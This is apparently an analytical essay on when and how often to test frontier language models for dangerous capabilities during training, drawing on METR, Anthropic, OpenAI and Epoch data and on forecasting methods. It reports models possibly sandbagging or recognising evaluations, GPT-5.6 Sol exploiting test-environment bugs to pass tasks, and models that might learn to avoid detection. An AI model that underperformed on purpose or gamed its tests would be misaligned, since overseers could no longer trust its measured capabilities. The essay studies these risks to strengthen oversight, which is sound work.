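A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August report says a model could do this on its own or because people instruct it to. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. If they do, that one cause could affect every test in a series.

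For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and similar signs, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

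If a grader finds no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% of transcripts. If the grader catches only 60% of cases, the limit rises to 0.5%. But the check mostly relies on visible signs in the text, and Anthropic concedes that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape it.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which scores fell during training, since a model that began to underperform partway through might show such a drop. It found eight out of roughly 200. Two were nearly saturated research tests, three reflected more frequent refusals, and one came from an unrelated quirk. The other two were both in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, and Anthropic could not clearly explain them but thought the cause was probably benign. This check would miss an ability that the model never showed, because the scores would stay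 low throughout.

In another experiment, researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test and found no significant change in scores on two sets of biology questions. This is evidence against sandbagging on those questions, but it is limited because the same technique reduced but did not eliminate signs of test recognition in a separate scenario.

A more independent check would compare dangerous skills with related harmless ones. thezvi argues that this is probably the best defence, since a model that does well in ordinary biology but unexpectedly badly in dangerous biology should prompt questions. Finding no suspicious behaviour may also become less reassuring over time. METR (2026) says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

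### One model, three scores

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task didn't allow, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
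|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate of task length is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 50 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under the other two rules.

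None of the three rules for scoring cheating attempts suits every purpose. Counting them as successes would overstate the model's ability, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that it can do the research task. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting the attempts as failures could hide an ability the model would have shown without cheating. For a cyber threshold, exploiting the test environment may itself be evidence of the dangerous skill.

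METR called none of the estimates robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. In Bayesian terms, its judgment depended mostly on the prior and outside evidence.

### What a developer would have to publish

To let outsiders calculate a detection curve, a developer would first have to publish the threshold, the scale it uses to measure how far a model exceeds that threshold, and a fixed test procedure. The procedure should state the number of attempts, the elicitation methods, the staff time and how evaluators will treat cheating. If evaluators choose any of these after seeing the results, the curve no longer describes the test they ran.

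The developer would then need models with known abilities on both sides of the threshold, including many only slightly above it. One team should prepare them and another should test them without knowing which have the capability. The developer should publish every hit, miss and false alarm, because a detection rate means little if the test also flags most harmless models.

The results should also identify which specimens came from the same original model and which tests shared staff, software or elicitation methods, so that outsiders can estimate how closely misses are related. Twenty-nine detections in 29 versions of one model do not establish, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90% across different models, just as 29 inspections of one crack would not establish that rate for other cracks. The military handbook has a separate analysis for repeated inspections of the same flaws.

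METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an assurance checklist for GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, and an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. Such evidence is relatively easy to provide and can justify a higher estimate of the probability of detection, but it doesn't measure how that probability changes near the threshold.

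The hardest part is showing that a detection-rate curve measured on specimens, the models in which researchers have hidden an ability, applies to a new frontier model. Researchers can hide an ability in a small model because they already know how to bring it out. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a developer could only test specimens with similar, milder abilities and explain why it expects the detection rate to apply to the more dangerous one.

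## How often have capabilities jumped before?

A developer that has never observed a dangerous capability can still look at how often other capabilities have appeared, much as nuclear engineers use the failure rates of similar valves. For a language model, the closest comparable data are gains between successive models, gains between checkpoints of one training run, and developers' announcements that they had reached a threshold. Gains between checkpoints are the most relevant to the scheduling problem, but frontier developers publish the least about them.

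### Steps between released models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The table lists four successive record scores on the index, starting with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval | Step from the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
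| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |

The intervals for o1-mini and o1 don't overlap, so the six-point step is probably real. The two smaller steps could be mostly measurement error.

The size of a step depends partly on how long the developer waited between models, so a large step isn't necessarily a sudden gain. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would give 3.7 points over the 96 days between o1-mini and o1. Only about 2.3 points of that step are above the trend. From o1 to o3, OpenAI gained 4.4 points in 120 days, almost exactly the trend.

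The larger change was in the trend. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. In other Epoch tables, which differ slightly from this one, GPT-4 scores 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 in September 2026. The index therefore rose about 11 points in the 18 months before o1-mini and about 30 in the two years after it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

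If we count that as one change of recipe in three and a half years, the rate is about 0.3 a year. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from 0.007 to 1.6 a year, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. The estimate is also biased upwards, because we chose the period after noticing the change.

Large steps account for a disproportionate share of threshold crossings. A threshold placed at random in the 10.4 points between o1-mini and o3 has a 58% chance of falling within the single step to o1. In that case, a developer that tested only finished models would know that the crossing happened during that step, but not whether it came early or late in training. The steps also can't be converted into a hazard per doubling of compute, because the index scores released models and OpenAI doesn't publish the compute used for each one.

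### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate, form a longer series. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon grew by about four doublings in the 23 months between the first two models, 1.8 in the next five and a half months, and 0.6 in the three and a half after that. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

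The middle stretch may not be a real jump, even though it shows a doubling every three months instead of every six, because the uncertainty for one model can be larger than the whole step from its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to limited test data. That limit is two doublings above the estimate, while the step from GPT-5 was about half a doubling.

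Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. A developer whose threshold required reliable success would have recorded no progress from a model that set a record at 50%. Whether a capability appears to have jumped can therefore depend on the success rate the threshold requires.

### Checkpoints within one run

The hazard in the example run applies between neighbouring checkpoints, where the data and most of the recipe stay the same. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo have published checkpoints from throughout training, with 154 for each Pythia model. Anyone can score these checkpoints on many tasks and count how often a score rises above chance within a given stretch of training. The models are too small to have severe capabilities, so this count gives a rate only for ordinary skills.

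Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance but GPT-3 did not, which is under 7% of the more than 200 tasks in the benchmark. A hazard is the chance that a skill the model still lacks will emerge, so its denominator must exclude tasks on which GPT-3 had already beaten chance. There were some of these, so the share among the remaining tasks must be higher. The figure also compares two models trained with different recipes, so it doesn't measure how often skills emerge over a stretch of training.

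Frontier developers have better data than this. Anthropic's check for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 used scores on roughly 200 tasks from different points in training. Those scores would also show on how many tasks performance rose sharply between checkpoints, and on how many it stayed flat. Publishing these counts, without details of the tasks, would give outsiders the first base rate for capability jumps within a frontier model's training run.

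### Declared crossings

Since 2025, developers have announced that several models reached, or might have reached, their capability thresholds.

| Threshold | Last model judged below it | First model treated as above it | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI, High in biology | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Yes |
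| OpenAI, High in cyber | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No |
| Anthropic, faster AI research | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | None; the company expects future models to meet it | Based on a forecast |

Opus 4 triggered ASL-3, a set of security and misuse safeguards, because evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI was equally tentative about ChatGPT Agent, saying in a statement quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold.

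The test results behind that decision were mixed. Agent answered four of ten questions on one biology benchmark, where o3 had averaged 1.5, and did about as well as o3 on several others. With only ten questions, a score of four is compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 74%, a range that includes o3's 15%.

A precautionary declaration doesn't show that a model crossed the threshold between two checks, because the crossing may not have happened yet. Astra comes closest to giving a proper interval, since OpenAI says it meets the Critical threshold and describes GPT-5.6 Sol as its previous frontier model for cyber work. But the start of that interval is only as reliable as the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol.

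### A rate from OpenAI's declarations

OpenAI's four thresholds in biology and cyber give enough history for a rough calculation. The period runs from o3's release on 16 April 2025 to 1 September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Each threshold counts until OpenAI declared it crossed. The company had announced no crossing of the Critical threshold in biology, so that one counts for the whole period. This gives three declarations in 3.8 threshold-years, or 0.79 per threshold-year.

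| What counts | Crossings | Threshold-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every declaration | 3 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| Crossings that OpenAI has confirmed | 2 | 5.5 | 0.36 |
| High thresholds only | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Critical thresholds only | 1 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Critical thresholds, counted from the date the field reached High | 1 | 1.7 | 0.59 |

The second row excludes the precautionary declarations but still has two crossings, because a model at the Critical level must also have passed High. The last row suits a developer whose model is already at High and who wants to know how soon Critical might follow. That took about seven months in cyber, while in biology it had not happened after more than thirteen months.

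To compare these rates with the example run, suppose effective compute doubles four to eight times a year, which gives a hazard between 0.045 and 0.47 per doubling. Under the costs assumed earlier, checking every quarter-doubling costs at most 25% more than the best schedule for any hazard in that range. The chance of a crossing in the last doubling, however, ranges from 4% to 38%, which is too wide to decide whether to continue training.

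Sampling error widens the range. If crossings arrive at random, three events are compatible with any rate from 0.16 to 2.3 a year. Ending the observation period on the day of a declaration also raises the estimate somewhat.

### Are milder crossings a fair guide?

The claim that nobody has observed a crossing now holds only for the most severe capabilities, such as the Critical level in biology or the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to the latter.

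There is a reasonable case for using the rate at which models have crossed milder thresholds to estimate the rate for severe ones. The same companies train the models in much the same way, and a severe capability often requires more of the skills that a milder one needs. In OpenAI's cyber record, Critical followed High within a year, which supports this.

The objection is that companies don't place thresholds at random. A company writing a safety policy wants a threshold it can use soon, so it is likely to set the lowest one a little above its current models' capabilities. A short wait before models reach that threshold therefore reflects where the company put it as well as how fast models improve. Higher thresholds are further away and may require something the lower ones don't, such as laboratory skills that a model can't practise on text. In the table, models reached High thresholds at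 five times the rate of Critical ones, as we would expect if the objection is right, but with three events the difference could be chance.

A developer could use the milder crossings to estimate how fast models approach a threshold, and then separately estimate how far away the severe threshold is. Applying the rate of milder crossings directly to a severe capability assumes that the severe threshold is about as far away as the milder ones were. Where a field has already reached High, the rate in the last row of the table is the most relevant, although it is based on only one event.

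### Anthropic's acceleration

All the rates per year assume that each year of development brings roughly as much progress as the one before. METR's two reports of 5 November 2026 give reasons to doubt this. One assesses how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and the other reviews the company's August risk report.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement is a little wider, and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It also reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

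METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer internal models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October. If only released models are counted, thezvi argues, one could describe the data as a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace.

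The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection, which Rodriguez calls the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, Ord puts the acceleration at about 1.4. Anthropic's figures lend this some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of the earlier models, while Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 above it. Rodriguez, citing the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, replies that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence.

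The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. Epoch's frontier, which takes the best model from any developer, has risen in a straight line since September 2024. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German translation. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently or if further automation speeds up research.

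### When did Anthropic reach its threshold?

These estimates matter for the table of crossings because Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of research itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this threshold doesn't require a model's capabilities to reach any fixed level. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

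Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July and said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR considered it plausible that the company had already passed a factor of two by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

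On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026) and said that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, the company declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

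If the crossing came by 15 July, Anthropic declared it at least 118 days late. If the pace had not yet doubled by November, the declaration was early, which the policy allows. The published data fit both accounts because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2. In an October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and in a November filing it added that this had already happened.

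### A hazard counted in months

Suppose a developer thinks a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 30 index points. If its models improve at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, they have an 11% chance of crossing the threshold in the next three months. At 1.9 times that pace, the chance is 22%, so a monthly hazard rate estimated from the older, slower period would be about half the true one.

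Fixed assessment intervals in a safety policy also become less protective when progress speeds up. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed six months between assessments. At 1.9 times the old pace, six months brings as much progress as eleven months used to.

Counting doublings of raw training compute wouldn't correct for this, because faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. If compute and better algorithms each contributed half of the old growth in effective compute, algorithmic gains must now arrive three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. A period that used to bring four doublings from compute and four from algorithms would now bring four from compute and twelve from algorithms, but a developer that counted only compute would still count four.

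The developer can correct the schedule without knowing the acceleration precisely. Under the square-root rule, the developer would run 1.4 times as many checks per month if each month of undetected training does the same harm as before, and 1.9 times as many if the harm grows with the model's progress. Assuming an acceleration of 1.9 when the true figure is Ord's 1.4 or METR's upper limit of 2.8 adds less than 2% to the cost if the harm per month is constant, and less than 8% if it grows with progress.

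A bigger risk is that the pace keeps changing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view shifted several times during the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. A developer that uses months as its unit should therefore re-estimate the pace before each run, using both its released and unreleased models.

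### Errors in the record

Changing the test set can create or remove a jump. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 on its general index, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On an older version of the same index, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the two models scored 61.2 and 60.9, a gap of only 0.3 points. Anyone counting jumps should score old and new models on the same version, then check whether the same jumps appear on other versions.

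Saturated tests understate further gains in capability. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. The test could not have recorded a gain larger than 21.5 points, however much better Astra was. Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from recent flaws, noze reports. That version leaves room to measure Astra's successors, but its scores can't be compared with the older ones.

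Some crossings go unrecorded because nobody looks for them or publishes the results. Transformer notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information, and that outside testers then got it to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Developers can also mistake a missing result for a negative one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative.

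Developers also change thresholds as their models approach them. In spring 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, one of Anthropic's triggers was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. By July 2026, the corresponding test was whether a model could replace the company's entire research staff. Between those dates, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model met the entry-level threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but the record will never show when a model crossed the original threshold.

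Such a change also makes the hazard look lower than it was, because the developer starts measuring the time to a harder threshold just when models had become likely to cross the old one. A developer can avoid this by continuing to test against the old wording as well and publishing the crossing dates for both versions.

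## Can tests on smaller models stand in for the frontier run?

The hazard estimated from past crossings was uncertain by a factor of ten. A developer could try to cause a crossing early, instead of waiting for more, by giving a smaller model enough help to show the ability. Manufacturers do something similar with parts that should last for decades. They run the parts in harsh conditions until some fail, then calculate how long such parts would last in ordinary use.

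### Making a part fail sooner

Engineers call this accelerated life testing. They raise the temperature or another stress above its normal level and extrapolate the results back to normal conditions (Escobar and Meeker, 2007, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). They justify the extrapolation with a physical model, or with a fitted curve and enough experience of similar parts, but Escobar and Meeker note that the justification may be incorrect.

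For heat, the usual model is the Arrhenius relationship, which reflects the fact that chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures. The typical life of a part at absolute temperature T is

L(T) = A exp(Ea / kT)

where A is a constant for the product and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, which depends on the failure mechanism. For a stress U such as voltage, engineers often use an inverse power law, L(U) = K U^(−n). *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) gives a combined formula for parts under both kinds of stress.

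Suppose half of a batch of parts fail within 1,000 hours at 150°C, and half of another batch within 3,340 hours at 125°C. The ratio of the two lives implies an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. The acceleration factor between 125°C and normal use at 50°C is then

exp[(Ea / k)(1/323 − 1/398)] ≈ 114

Half of the parts should therefore last 3,340 × 114 hours at 50°C, or about 43 years. If the activation energy were really 0.6, the factor would be 58 instead of 114.

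The factor also makes a record without failures more informative. If 100 parts each run for 1,000 hours at 125°C and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 33,000 hours. If the hazard is constant, that limit corresponds to one failure per 3.8 million hours at 50°C.

This holds only if the higher stress speeds up the same failure mechanism that operates in normal use. In one example from *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024), engineers kept their tests at or below 250°C to avoid an unexpected change of mechanism.

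A mechanism that heat barely speeds up is harder to guard against. Suppose the same parts also corrode, with an activation energy of 0.2, and corrosion alone would destroy half of them within 50,000 hours at 50°C. At 125°C this would take about 12,900 hours, and most of the parts would already have failed from the other cause by then. The engineers would probably never notice the corrosion, so they would predict a life of 43 years for parts that typically last less than six.

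### The equivalent for a language model

For a language model, the stress is any help that makes a smaller model show an ability early, such as fine-tuning, extra attempts, tools or hints. The acceleration factor is how many times more training compute an unaided model would need to perform as well. If a model with help matches an unaided model trained with four times the compute, the factor is 4, or two doublings. The help must bring forward the same skill that more training would produce. If a small model has only memorised the answers, the developer can't use its score to predict when a larger model will be able to work them out.

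Some help counts as elicitation. If the developer's fixed elicitation effort includes fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a small model that shows the ability after such fine-tuning has already crossed the threshold. Only help beyond that effort, such as giving the model half of a worked solution, can provide evidence about a later crossing.

### Fine-tuning as the stress

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models would begin to beat chance on a task, using only models that did not yet do so. They tested checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four tasks: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Without fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored close to chance on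 all four, while the larger models beat chance by the end of training.

When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on a task, weaker models began to beat chance, and more examples moved the starting point further back. They described this with an "emergence law". For a model with pretraining loss L that they had fine-tuned on D examples,

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), where E(D) = m (log D)^α + C

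The score stays at a floor, B, until the loss falls to a threshold, E(D), that depends on the number of examples, D. As the loss falls further, the score rises in a straight line. The law was fitted to the smallest models only. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which unaided models are predicted to start improving.

On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the true point. The researchers then removed the best checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, it could predict models trained with 4.3 times as much compute. The multiple was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

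Snell and colleagues measured these distances already knowing when each capability emerged. A developer facing a new capability wouldn't know whether it resembled MMLU or CommonsenseQA in this respect. The method also succeeded on all four tasks, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a method that works only 47% of the time.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats may also be generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, none of which solved more than 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The law predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to check this on. The predicted point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could more than double the model size.

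The law predicts when a score rises above chance, which usually happens before a model reaches a threshold for serious harm. This makes it more useful as an early warning than as an estimate of when the model will reach that threshold.

### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

Another way to get a signal from a small model is to give it far more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models try each problem until they succeeded once or twice, with a limit of 100,000 attempts. If a model needs K attempts to succeed r times, its estimated success rate is r/K. A model that looks incapable on an ordinary test may succeed once in 50,000 attempts, and a slightly larger one once in 20,000.

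Hu and colleagues argued that the success rate p should depend on the number of parameters N as

p = exp(−c N^(−α))

so that a plot of log(−log p) against log N is a straight line. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, their best method predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, the same method predicted 0.31% when the true rate was 0.26%.

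These forecasts are accurate, but they cover only a small increase in compute. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute (1.4 doublings) as the next largest.

The method also needs cheap attempts and an automatic way to check them, which rules out many realistic tests. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), one attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack from the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

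Developers can make fewer attempts by extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each query in a set would draw a harmful answer from a model. They found that −log p for the most effective queries falls roughly as a power of the number of queries sampled.

For example, suppose the best of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Multiplying the number of queries by ten reduces −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, so the best of 100,000 queries should work about 2% of the time.

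Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from small samples of queries on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, any response containing a key piece of information counted. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would elicit such a response more than half the time.

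Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few queries to many on one fixed model, so their method doesn't provide a rate per doubling of training. It is useful for estimating how often a capability evaluation would miss something that users could find later. Even there, they assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones, while a real attacker would adapt.

### Hints from a known solution

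A later method can forecast much further ahead. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models hints of varying strength and measured how their scores rose. One kind of hint shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third kind, logit mixing, lets a stronger "teacher" model influence the choice of each token.

The tests used Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. Without hints, every model below 10^22 operations scored 2% or less on GSM8K. With half the words of a solution visible, even a model trained with 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%, which is better than an unaided model trained with over 100 times as much compute.

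Scores depended on compute and hints in a similar way, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both in one formula:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the strength of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F, L and A set the floor and the ends of the curve. Raising H by one has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁, so a hint of strength H has an acceleration factor of 10^(β₂H/β₁). Setting H to zero gives the forecast of a larger model's unaided score.

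With logit mixing, the formula fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many (10^23) to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low.

Unaided scores rose from near the floor to 25.9% over the last tenfold increase in compute, an average gain of about seven points per doubling. At that rate, an error of three points would shift the estimated crossing by a little under half a doubling of compute.

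This accuracy depended on repeated small runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the small models with several random seeds and averaged the scores. The mean error across nine forecasts was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 points when the forecasts used only the original models, most of which had a single seed. By the same conversion, 10.2 points is about one and a half doublings.

The longest forecast covers one series of models on school maths. van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the two hinting methods that need no teacher on four families of released models, using competition maths and a hard general exam. Including Delphi, these forecasts beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. The headline results leave out pairings in which no model succeeded without hints, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. van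 Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety evaluations.

Hints can also help with abilities that appear only after post-training. A base model, which has only been pretrained, usually can't use the tools needed to fix a bug in a large program. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took successful attempts by frontier models and reran the program's tests after every code change to find the step that solved the problem. They then gave a base model everything before that step and measured whether it could supply the step itself.

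Yu and colleagues compared ten base models with the scores of the finished models that developers had built from them. The probability that a base model gave to the decisive step ranked the models in almost the same order as the finished models' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.964. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.394. When Yu and colleagues put three of the base models through identical fine-tuning, the ranking by probability again matched the ranking by score.

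A developer could use the probes to predict which checkpoint is more likely to become a good programmer, but not whether it will cross a particular threshold. The probes also depend on successful attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. For a capability that no model has shown, people would have to write the successful attempts, and a model might predict human work less accurately than another model's work.

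### How much of the example run the forecasts cover

In the example run, the developer has one finished model and wants to know what will happen over the next four doublings. The table shows how much of the run each forecast would not cover if the developer made it before the run began.

| Forecast | Reach in compute | Reach in doublings | Doublings left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, MMLU | 4.3 times | 2.1 | 1.9 |
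| Fine-tuning, GSM8K | 3.9 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning, CoLA | 2.3 times | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Massive sampling, programming | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Hints with a teacher, GSM8K | 1,000 times | 10.0 | None |

A forecast that extends to four times the compute covers the first two of the run's four doublings. If the run takes 160 days at a steady rate, that coverage ends on day 40. At a constant hazard of 0.1 per doubling, the chance of a crossing during the last two doublings is 18%. For the assessor who expects a crossing at about five doublings, more than 90% of the run's total risk lies in those last two.

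The developer can extend the forecast by repeating it during the run. Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints from one run worked as well as separate models with the same pretraining loss. A forecast from the eighth checkpoint, on day 40, would therefore reach the end of the run if the method still worked two doublings ahead. If the capability behaved like CommonsenseQA, a forecast from the twelfth checkpoint, on day 80, would reach only day 152.

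Very small models are cheaper to train, but they can give misleading results unless researchers tune them carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no clear relationship between size and prediction error. With 256 combinations, they could extrapolate accurately from models with up to 34 million parameters to one with 268 million.

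At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tried four random settings would have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A small model that fails a stressed test may therefore have failed because its settings were poor.

Lourie and colleagues also found that extrapolating much further than this magnified small sampling errors. Their forecasts were of prediction error, which indicates a model's capabilities only while the training data stay the same. A developer that changes its data for the frontier run can't rely on that link. (The next section examines forecasts from curves fitted without any added stress.)

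### Abilities that small models never show

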